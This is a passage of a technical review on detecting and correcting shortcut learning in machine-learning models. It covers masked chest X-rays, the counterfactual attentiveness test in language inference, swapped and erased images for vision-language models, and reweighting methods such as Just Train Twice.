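| **Bottom** | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

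Retraining with any one of the nine squares removed gave 0.90 or 0.91, so masking one part of the chest would do almost nothing to hide a patient's race.

The obvious explanations did not account for the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. The networks also did well when Gichoya and colleagues used images from only one hospital or one type of machine, so a scanner artifact is an unlikely explanation.

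Race can be a nuisance variable even when the network is not being tested on predicting race. Suppose that 60% of the patients with a disease in a dataset are Black, compared with 40% of those without it. A network that sees only the edges of the X-rays, but can tell each patient's race, can reach an AUC of 0.60 for the disease. At a hospital where the two percentages are equal, the same network would have an AUC of 0.50.

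If information about race can be spread across a whole X-ray without any radiologist noticing, the same could be true of information about a disease. For example, a long illness can change a patient's muscles, fat and bones, and a network might detect traces of those changes at the edge of the film. Masking only the places where doctors look for the disease would not remove those traces.

### Signs of disease outside the mask

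Some signs of disease outside the expected region are well known. Melanomas tend to be large, so the size of the box hiding a lesion is informative. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down, and a patient with a collapsed lung may have a tube in the chest to drain the air. A critic could argue that these signs are legitimate medical evidence and that a network using them isn't taking a shortcut.

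A feature counts as semantic here only if it has a clinical link to the diagnosis and its relation to the diagnosis stays the same across settings. Posture doesn't meet the second condition. If a hospital X-rays every patient on a ward lying down, posture doesn't help identify which of them have pneumonia. A chest drain is a reliable sign of a collapsed lung, but doctors insert it after making the diagnosis, so it doesn't help find the patients who still need one.

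The best control for posture, age and other recorded facts is to compare patients who are alike in those respects. If 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it are lying down, a network that detects only posture will have an AUC of 0.80 overall, but 0.50 among the patients who are lying down and 0.50 among the rest. Sourget and colleagues compared the network's AUC with that of a model based on the recorded facts. Measuring the AUC within each group is more informative, because a network may combine posture with other cues.

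The same approach works for tubes. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on 24,000 whole X-rays from CheXpert to detect collapsed lungs. They tested them on 300 healthy lungs or other conditions and 300 collapsed lungs, changing only which collapsed lungs they included:

| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
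|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an even larger gap for a network trained on NIH, which scored 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without. Part of the gap could arise because lungs with drains are worse affected and easier to recognize. Masking the lungs would remove most of that visible difference. If a network trained on masked X-rays scored well on patients with drains but at chance on those without, it would probably be using the drain as its cue.

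If disease is visible outside the mask, the mask needs to be larger. Fluid from an effusion collects around the lungs, so a mask that follows their outline can leave some of it visible. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a larger region that contains the lungs, the heart and a margin around them. In three collections, an average of 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased fell inside this region, so hiding it would remove almost all the disease a radiologist would mark.

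None of these controls accounts for clinical signals that people cannot see. The best available test for those is to apply the same mask to images from other hospitals, where an effect of the disease on the body should also appear. Sourget and colleagues came close to this by testing their PadChest networks on NIH X-rays. The networks trained with a box over the lungs scored only 0.52 to 0.58, but the NIH X-rays were unmasked, and these networks had not been trained on images with visible lungs. The low scores could reflect the unfamiliar images as much as the loss of a shortcut.

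A signal can carry over to other hospitals without being a sign of disease. The skin-lesion networks kept their AUC of about 0.71 on the Atlas with most of the image covered, partly because of the size and position of the box. Race is recognizable at every hospital tested, but its relation to a disease can differ between hospitals. The evidence for a real clinical signal would be much stronger if the score also persisted among patients of similar age and race, imaged in the same posture, without tubes and on the same scanner. If the score fell to chance when one of these factors was held fixed, that would suggest that factor is the shortcut.

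## Whether models trained on full inputs use the surviving shortcut

When a corrupted-input model reveals a shortcut, a model trained on full inputs may use the shortcut, the intended content or both. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that accidentally give away the answers. The person can learn only from the giveaways if we hide the material they are supposed to use, but may still learn to do the task properly if we show them everything.

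Deleting part of the test input can give misleading results for a model trained on full inputs, as described earlier. Most of the tests below therefore replace that part with something of the same kind, so the model still receives two sentences or a complete image.

### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on premises and hypotheses together. The full-input model must use the premise for some examples, but it could still rely on the hypothesis alone whenever that is enough to predict the label.

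To check, they selected test pairs that a shortcut could solve, meaning that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases from both sentences had labeled them correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field. In the edited premise she rides it across the Sahara, so the label becomes "entailment". A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer both times, so it gets the edited pair wrong whenever it got the original right.

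There were 50 edited pairs for each change of label. The full-input model's accuracy on them was:

| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The full-input model averaged 73%. The word-based classifier scored 16%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so counting words cannot explain the full-input model's success. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples of a related task, deciding whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On these, the full-input model scored 75% to 76% and the word-based classifier scored 24.3%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

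The paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%, which overlooks the 42% result. With 50 pairs the standard error is about 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model scored 90% on pairs that started as contradictions, so entailment is not hard to recognize in general. The low score may be because the reasons and purposes common in SNLI's neutral hypotheses remain after the edit. The edited premises may also support those details only indirectly.

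Some of the drop from 91% to 73% probably comes from unclear examples. A second person labeled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 85% (1/3 + 0.78 · 2/3).

### Replacing the premise at random

Writing new premises by hand is slow. Elazar and colleagues automated the idea in their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test, which relies on a *default label*, the one that fits two unrelated inputs. In MNLI, the default label is "neutral". The test has three steps:

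1. Keep the examples for which the model predicts a label other than the default.
2. Replace the premise in each with the premise of another, randomly chosen example.
3. Measure how often the prediction changes, averaged over five random replacements.

Writing M for the model, p for the original premise, p′ for the random one and h for the hypothesis, the result is

attentiveness = P( M(p′, h) ≠ M(p, h) | M(p, h) ≠ default label )

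A model that ignores the premise scores 0%. A model that recognizes every unrelated pair scores 100%.

The test assumes that random pairs are unrelated, so Elazar and colleagues checked 50 by hand in each dataset. The expected change of label was right for 92% to 100% of the pairs in the ten datasets they used. They dropped SNLI, where the neutral label was right for only 70%. SNLI's sentences often mention the same few kinds of people, and its annotators assumed, where possible, that both sentences were about the same person. A sentence about a man at a chalkboard therefore contradicts one about a person hiking with a big bag, and a model that uses both sentences could correctly answer "contradiction".

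These are the results for RoBERTa-large on five of the datasets. The task in QQP and PAWS is to decide whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing. WANLI is another language-inference dataset, and SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about passages.

| Dataset | Majority level | Trained on one part | Trained on both | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.4 | 59.7 | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 51.7 | 75.4 | 99.6 |
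| QQP | 63.2 | 77.7 | 92.1 | 99.9 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 55.8 | 95.7 | 78.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (question only) | 33.4 | 96.5 | 84.9 | 98.2 |

On MNLI, the hypothesis alone reveals a lot about the label, and the full-input model often keeps its answer when the premise changes. On QQP, a classifier that sees only one question also clearly beats always guessing the most common label, but the full-input model almost always changes its answer when the other question changes.

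The question-only score on SQuAD 2.0 is misleading, although it seems to show a more extreme case of the same disagreement. Elazar and colleagues made the question-only inputs by inserting the correct answer into an unrelated passage. A model can pick out the answer as the phrase that doesn't belong, which may be why the question-only model outscored the full-input one.

The results on PAWS disagree in the opposite direction. One sentence alone gives no advantage, yet the full-input model answers "paraphrase" for 21% of the unrelated pairs. PAWS pairs share most of their words, so the model saw hardly any unrelated sentences in training. Its mistakes may come from that unfamiliarity instead of a shortcut, and the same may be true of some mistakes on MNLI.

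Elazar and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of six kinds of model on MNLI. In five of the six, the larger version was more accurate but less attentive. For example, BERT's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.3% with size, while its attentiveness fell from 74.6% to 64.3%.

GPT-3 showed the same pattern as the number of worked examples in its prompt increased. Going from no examples to nine raised its accuracy on MNLI from 53.7% to 77.4% but lowered its attentiveness from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized MNLI's labels, which would help on the original pairs but not on new combinations. That could account for low attentiveness, but it does not obviously explain why adding examples would lower it. GPT-3 may also have leaned toward "neutral" until the examples taught it to use the other labels, since this test rewards predicting "neutral" when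 in doubt. A model can still score high on both measures, as Flan-T5-XL did with 89.5% accuracy and 98.9% attentiveness without any examples.

For questions about photographs, replacing the image changed BLIP's answers 65.1% of the time, and replacing the question changed them 89.6% of the time. By the paper's definition of attentiveness, BLIP was more attentive to the questions, although the paper describes the result as greater attentiveness to images.

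### Four models with the same accuracy

A small example shows how models with the same accuracy can differ. Suppose a test set has 100 contradictions and 100 neutral pairs. The word "no" appears in the hypothesis of 90 contradictions and 10 neutral pairs, so a hypothesis-only model can score 90%. We give both sentences to four full-input models:

- The word model answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "no".
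- The comparison model checks the hypothesis against the premise and is right for 90% of the pairs with each label, whether or not they contain "no".
- The fallback model makes the same comparison if the sentences are about the same subject, and otherwise looks for "no".
- The topic model answers "neutral" if the sentences are about different subjects, and otherwise looks for "no".

In the original test set, both sentences in every pair are about the same subject. All four models therefore score 90%, and each answers "contradiction" for 100 pairs. We then replace the premises of those 100 pairs with unrelated ones. The word model keeps all of its answers, while the comparison model changes all of its answers to "neutral".

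The fallback model keeps its answer whenever the hypothesis contains "no". The word appears in 81 of the 90 contradictions the model had identified and 1 of the 10 neutral pairs it had mislabeled, so it changes only 18 of these 100 answers. For context editing, we take the 180 pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets right and rewrite each premise so that it keeps the same subject but makes the other label correct.

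| Model | Accuracy | Attentiveness | Accuracy on edited premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Fallback | 90% | 18% | 90% |
| Topic | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The random swap correctly separates the word model from the comparison model, but it misclassifies the fallback model, which never uses the shortcut on ordinary pairs, and the topic model, which always does. Context editing classifies all four models correctly because the new premises resemble the original ones.

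In a real counterpart to this example, Elazar and colleagues trained T5-large on MNLI with and without extra pairs that combined a hypothesis with a random premise and the label "neutral". Accuracy was 89.3% both times, but the extra pairs raised attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%. They may have taught the model to compare the sentences, or only to notice when they are unrelated, as the topic model does. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on shared words could also get a nearly perfect score.

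Some shortcuts require both sentences, so replacing the premise with a random one removes them along with the meaning. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) studies one such cue, whether the premise or the hypothesis uses more common words. Language models relied on this cue more after fine-tuning on inference data, and they did poorly on pairs where it pointed to the wrong label. Sorting test pairs by whether a cue points to the right label doesn't require editing the inputs, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

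For multiple-choice questions, we can keep the options and change the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) built a set of 820 questions this way by searching six commonsense datasets for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a wrong option for the other. Both questions in a pair get the same two options, so a model that ignores the question gets exactly one of them right.

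Twelve language models often beat chance on the original questions when they saw only the answer options. When they saw the questions too, their ranking was nearly the same on the original and new sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, so no model's rank seems to depend on the options alone. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve models relied on the options to a similar degree, so it is weak evidence of how much any of them relied on the options.

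### The same image with and without the cue

Patients with a chest drain may differ from those without one in other ways, so it would be better to compare two versions of the same X-ray that differ only in the drain. *Noise or Signal* made a similar comparison in its random-background tests by cutting and pasting parts of images, but a drain or a pacemaker is much harder to cut out.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) erase pacemakers from X-rays with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They add noise to an X-ray and then remove the noise in small steps, adjusting the image at each step so that a separate classifier becomes less likely to detect a pacemaker. A mask keeps the original pixels wherever the edited image differs little from the original. The same procedure can add a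 pacemaker to an X-ray without one.

They tested the method on networks whose training data contained a cue of known strength. In one set of experiments, 100%, 75% or 50% of the training patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. At 50%, the data were balanced and the pacemaker was no help in predicting the diagnosis. The table gives the average change in a network's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the cue was added or removed:

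| Diagnosis and cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Using the cue would not have helped the networks trained on balanced data, but their confidence still changed by up to 0.12. Much of that is probably a reaction to other changes in the image. The direction of the change helps distinguish this reaction from use of the cue. Removing a pacemaker lowered confidence by 0.40 on average in the network trained at 100%. In the balanced network, increases and decreases almost canceled out, for an average change of 0.01.

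Averaging does not help if the generator makes the same unwanted change every time. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts usually occur together in its training data, the generator may also shrink the heart when it erases the pacemaker. A network that uses only the heart would then appear to depend on the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, but they acknowledge that the generated images sometimes change more than intended.

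### Swapped X-rays

Many recent tests ask models that take both images and text about medical images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions such as whether an X-ray shows a given finding. They then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. Sometimes the correct answer stayed the same, and sometimes it was reversed. The table shows how many initially correct answers changed:

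| System | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. A single swap would have made it look as if Mistral used the X-ray to some extent. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3% overall, more than either system.

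The other three multimodal systems kept about half of their correct answers when a new X-ray reversed the correct answer. They may have relied on the question, but they could also have kept most of these answers because they misread the new X-ray or found the same misleading cue in both X-rays. RAD-DINO, which receives no text, must have done one or the other when it kept 40.5% of its answers.

A model can also use the X-ray without relying mainly on the diseased region. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked, RAD-DINO changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, while the three multimodal systems changed 17.5% to 33.5%. Yet RAD-DINO responded most to a change of X-ray, so much of what it uses probably lies outside the marked region.

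In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 40 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal with images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this drop as a sign that GPT-5 relies on learned associations between images and answers, though they note that the new images may be harder to interpret.

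The figures are also evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both versions of a question, so it can be right about at most one, and its two accuracies can add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 35% of the questions. The rise in GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.7% to 41.7% doesn't show that it was more robust, because those figures add up to only 78%, and a model that ignored the images could have produced them.

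### Erased lesions

Editing out only the lesion is a more precise test than replacing the whole image, but the edit can leave traces. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, controlled for this by making two edited copies of each image. In one, a program filled in the lesion to match its surroundings. In the other, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. If a model "denies" a finding when it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else, the effect of removing the lesion is

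P(denies | lesion erased) − P(denies | other area erased)

The difference is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that reacts only to signs of editing.

| Model | Correct when lesion is present | Reports erased lesion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
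| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 0.758 |

The question alone does not explain why the commercial models kept reporting erased lesions. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the image with plain gray, none of the nine commercial models they tested reported a finding, so a test with blank images would have missed the problem.

Incomplete erasure explains some of the models' reports of erased findings. Specialists looked at 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported it 64.6% of the time on those 16 images and 43.3% of the time on the 20 that the specialists judged free of it. Possible cues in those 20 include the surrounding tissue, a medical instrument or faint remains of the lesion that the specialists missed.

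Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in the same way, and it did far better than the others. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy with a polyp in only one frame, it did no better than the model it was built from. As with T5-large, training on the kind of example used in the test improved the score, but this doesn't show that the model would behave differently on ordinary inputs.

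### Models that can use either route

A model may use both the shortcut and the intended content, in which case changing only one at a time can fail to show that it uses either. Suppose a network reports a collapsed lung if it detects either the collapse or a chest drain. If an X-ray shows both, erasing the drain doesn't change the answer, and neither does editing the lung to look normal. Each test would suggest that the network ignores what was changed. We would have to remove both from the same X-ray, or test the effect of the drain on X-rays of patients with healthy lungs.

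The same problem arises when a model receives an X-ray along with text about it. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image but keeping the text lowered the accuracy of both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.83 to 0.82. The text alone may have been enough to answer the questions, so this small drop does not show that the models cannot use the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on X-rays with their radiology reports. Blocking the model's access to the report from the early layers onward made its answers more sensitive to a change of X-ray. A report is a legitimate source for an answer, so relying on it is not necessarily a shortcut.

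Comparing a model's answers with and without the image has a similar weakness. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that MedGemma-27B gave the same answer without the image 84% to 89% of the time. The model may have ignored the images, or it may have read them and reached the same answer.

A model can encode a feature without using it, so finding the feature in its activations does not show that the model uses it either. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) tested three multimodal models on images with altered content. The models' final layers contained enough information to reconstruct the altered content, even though the models did not use it in their answers. Finding that a network's activations encode a chest drain would likewise show only that the network could use it. To test whether it does, we would have to change those activations and see whether the diagnosis changes.

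## Using the corrupted-input model to correct another model

Swapping premises and erasing lesions both test an already trained full-input model. Researchers can get further evidence about what survived the corruption by training a new full-input model, steering it away from the corrupted-input model's predictions, and testing it on data where the link between nuisance and label is reversed. Steering should raise accuracy on that data if the corrupted-input model relied on nuisances, but lower it if that model relied on leaked semantics, because the new model will have learned to ignore features that still predict the label.

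### Reweighting

Puli and colleagues mainly use a method from their earlier paper *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. It gives each training example the weight

p(y) / p(y | T(x))

which is the overall frequency of the example's label divided by the probability that the corrupted-input model gives to that label. Examples that the corrupted-input model gets wrong have a small denominator, so they count more.

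A dataset might contain 500 photographs of cows and 500 of penguins, with 90% of each animal's photographs showing its usual background. A corrupted-input model that receives only the background would give a probability of 0.9 to the animal usually shown on it.

| Photographs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Cow on snow | 50 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 250 |
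| Penguin on snow | 450 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Penguin on grass | 50 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 250 |

In the weighted data, grass is as common under penguins as under cows, so the background no longer helps the new model tell the two animals apart. However, 100 unusual photographs carry half the weight, so the weighted collection provides only about as much statistical precision as 360 equally weighted photographs.

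What the new model learns depends on what the corrupted-input model used. In the shared setting from the proof of Theorem 1, semantics and nuisance each match the label 90% of the time. If the nuisance matches it only 10% of the time in the test data, the best models for the reweighted training data would score:

| Corrupted-input model uses | New model learns | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
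| Nothing | Both features, as in ordinary training | 50% |
| Nuisance | Semantics | 90% |
| Semantics | Nuisance | 10% |
| Both | Nothing | 50% |

A corruption that destroys everything therefore does no harm, since every weight is 1. A corruption that leaks semantics can do a lot.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains the new model on a fixed number of copies of each example that the corrupted-input model misclassifies. Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so the new model learns little from examples that the corrupted-input model already gets right. Debiased focal loss directly reduces the weight of those examples.

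Reweighting also needs accurate probabilities. If the background model gave the usual animal a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, each unusual photograph would get a weight of 50. Penguins would then make up 92% of the weight on grass, and the new model could learn the opposite shortcut. That model would score well on a test set that reverses the link, so a test set with no link is a safer check. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) analyzes a related family of methods and concludes that calibrating an overconfident first model can improve the corrected model on both familiar and shifted data.

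### How good the corruption has to be

Proposition 1 of Puli and colleagues bounds the distance between the training data reweighted with the corrupted-input model and an ideal version in which nuisance and label are independent and nothing else has changed. The distance is at most m · ε, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the label probabilities given the corrupted input and those given the nuisance itself, and m is the root-mean-square of 1/p(y | T(x)). Both averages are taken over the ideal data. The distance is zero for a semantic corruption that keeps everything the nuisance reveals about the label.

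Reweighting can work much less well when the corruption destroys part of the nuisance. Suppose the corruption removes the animal completely but also damages the scenery, so that grass looks like snow, or snow like grass, in one photograph out of eight. The best corrupted-input model is then 80% accurate instead of 90%. After reweighting, 77% of the animals are still on their usual background, compared with the ideal of 50%. Here m is 3.6 and ε is 0.26, so the bound is 0.96. The actual distance is 0.55, out of a maximum of 2.

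Nobody can calculate ε without labels for the nuisance, so the proposition explains what a good corruption is but doesn't help anyone recognize one.

### Birds and X-rays

For the Waterbirds experiment, Puli and colleagues trained on photographs in which 90% of waterbirds appear over water and 90% of landbirds over land, and reversed those proportions in the test set. For the X-ray experiment, the task was to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from a collection called MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, which contains images from a different hospital. The test set again reversed this. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

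| Correction | Waterbirds | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Frequency filter | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Masked center | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Known background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |

Shuffling patches works almost as well on Waterbirds as giving the method each photograph's background label. On the X-rays, masking the center closes 82% of the gap between ordinary training and training with hospital labels. The best mask covers about three quarters of the image, so the remaining border evidently contains much of what distinguishes the two hospitals.

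Puli and colleagues also measured how much information about the bird remains after shuffling. They built a version of Waterbirds with no correlation between bird type and background, then trained classifiers on shuffled images from it, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the bird.

| Patch width | Accuracy from the bird alone | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86% | below 70% |
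| 56 pixels | 73% | 84.9% |
| 28 pixels | 64% | 82.5% |
| 14 pixels | 58% | 86.9% |
| 7 pixels | 57% | 85.6% |

Using a model trained on uncorrupted inputs for the correction achieves almost nothing, as the worked example predicts. The correction does work with patches of 56 pixels, even though they still show enough of the bird for 73% accuracy. The corrupted-input model probably relied mostly on the background, which is the stronger cue in the ordinary training set. A successful correction is therefore evidence about what the corrupted-input model used, but the correction can succeed even when the corrupted inputs still reveal a lot about the bird.

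A leak can make correction reduce accuracy, as happened with the X-rays. Random cropping often leaves the heart visible, and correcting with a model trained on cropped images lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.9%. Using light Gaussian noise instead, which also leaves the heart visible, lowered it to 62.3%.

The intensity filter, which blackens every pixel above a brightness threshold, has a similar problem. Accuracy was 71.0% at the lowest of four thresholds and fell to 57.1% at the highest, which leaves more of the picture intact. Even the best setting closes only 35% of the gap. A likely reason is that the hospitals' scanners also differ in brightness. Some show the air in the lungs as white, so a filter strong enough to remove the heart also removes part of the evidence about the hospital.

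Gaussian noise gave 82.0% on Waterbirds, even though Puli and colleagues included it as a baseline that was not designed to remove semantics. They attribute this to the scenery filling most of a photograph while the bird fills little of it. A network can average out the noise over many similar patches, so if the scenery covers 36 patches and the bird covers 4, the averaged noise is three times as strong for the bird. On this account, noise is a semantic corruption for small objects on uniform backgrounds.

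This explanation came after the result, and the effect is erratic. Accuracy ranged from 74.1% to 83.9% across the four noise levels, and none matches the 82.0% in the main comparison. With JTT, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 71.0% at one noise level and 0.0% at the other three, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training.

### Shuffled words against a missing premise

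HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that punishes a model for treating shared words as a sign of entailment. "The lawyer thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the lawyer" have the same words, but neither implies the other. Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where ordinary training scored 63.6%:

| Basis for the correction | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
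|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 64.5% | 65.2% |
| Both sentences, shuffled in runs of three words | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Known overlap features | 66.3% | 69.3% |

Shuffling does better because it preserves the overlap in words between the premise and hypothesis. Dropping the premise hides that overlap, so a hypothesis-only model can't be used to reduce the new model's reliance on it. With four runs per method, the difference is clear for debiased focal loss but could be noise for product of experts.

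However, shuffling the words in a sentence is a poor way to corrupt its meaning. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT could extract nearly as much information from shuffled SNLI pairs as from ordinary ones. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) cites work in which inference models gave the same answer for many reorderings of a pair. The correction could therefore train a model to rely less on word meanings that are necessary for the task.

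One of Puli and colleagues' additional tests suggests that this happens. On pairs in which people had revised one sentence to change the label, ordinary training scored 68.8%. Debiased focal loss scored 65.5% with shuffled words and 69.3% with the premise removed, the reverse of their order on HANS. Product of experts with shuffled words scored almost as high as ordinary training. HANS concentrates on cases where word order determines the label, so a model that relied less on the words themselves would score higher on it, even if it did worse elsewhere.

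### Choosing the strength of the corruption

The validation data used to choose the patch size, mask size or filter threshold already encode knowledge of the nuisance. For reweighting, Puli and colleagues weighted the validation examples to make nuisance and label independent, which requires knowing each example's background or hospital. JTT used background labels for the validation photographs. For HANS, Puli and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from HANS's own training data to choose the length of the shuffled runs. The method does not need nuisance labels for the training set, but someone who suspected no particular nuisance could not have tuned it this way.

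For masks and patches, this objection bears more on how large the gain is than on whether there is one. Every mask size and every patch size beat ordinary training on both datasets, with masks giving between 86.2% and 86.9% on Waterbirds and between 73.6% and 78.7% on the X-rays. With the intensity filter on the X-rays, though, the correction can help or hurt depending on how it is tuned.

Puli and colleagues suggest including the uncorrupted method among the options, so that validation can reject a harmful corruption. This protection depends on the validation set. If backgrounds match labels there as often as in training, validation will favor a model that uses the shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) treats the case with no nuisance labels in either training or validation data as a separate and harder problem.

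### Weak, rare and absent shortcuts

Many correction methods, including the original JTT, depend on a first model learning the shortcut from uncorrupted inputs. This works best when the shortcut is strong. When Puli and colleagues weakened the link in Waterbirds so that the background predicted the bird only 75% of the time, JTT's accuracy on the worst group was 78.6%, only 2.5 points above ordinary training. Its accuracy rose to 84.6% when the first model was trained on images with shuffled patches, and to 85.2% when it was trained on images with the center masked.

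Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, went further and asked what happens if the shortcut is rare or does not exist. They used digits on colored backgrounds and CIFAR10 photographs with added damage such as blur. Their starting point was Learning from Failure, a method that trains two networks together and gives more weight to examples that the first one finds hard. They then trained that first network on shuffled patches:

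| Training data | Ordinary training | Uncorrupted first network | First network with shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all ten colors linked to a digit | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Digits, one color linked to a digit | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Digits, no link | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Photographs, no link | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

If only one color is linked to a digit, most examples contain no shortcut. A first network trained on uncorrupted images learns to recognize the digits in these examples by shape, so the examples have little influence on the new network's training, and it learns less about digits. Shuffling the first network's inputs prevents this by making the shapes unrecognizable.

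The correction works less well on photographs because color and texture survive the corruption. When image damage had no link to the label, anything the corrupted-input model learned had to be semantic, and the corrected network scored more than ten points below ordinary training. Patch size mattered much more than it had on Waterbirds. When one type of damage was linked to the label, accuracy was 63.1% with 8-pixel patches and at most 55.4% with patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training.

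The two groups' results for language inference also disagree. Both applied JTT with shuffled words to MNLI and measured accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation word. Puli and colleagues' accuracy rose from 67.9% with ordinary training to 74.3% with the correction, while Kuang and colleagues' fell from 76.4% to 75.7%. The corrected scores are similar, so the size of the benefit here depends more on how well the baseline was trained than on the correction.

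### Other uses and other failures

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's responses to predict which ones people will prefer. Reward models tend to favor long responses. Shen and colleagues trained a large model and a small one together as a product of experts, adding random noise to the small model's input to disrupt the meaning but leave the length detectable. They then kept only the large model, whose scores depended less on length. But the noise was not specific to length, so the small model may also have captured other coarse features, including some that people have good reason to prefer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that the approach has no theoretical justification and suits only biases that a single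 number can express.

Another objection is that a correction gives less weight to examples that can still be useful. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) found that a partial-input model's success on an example poorly predicts how the full-input model handles it. For instance, a pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis can still teach a model to compare the two sentences.

A correction may also fail to remove the shortcut from the new model. According to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), stronger correction made predictions less biased but made the shortcut easier to extract from the model's internal representations. Further training could lead the model to use the shortcut again.

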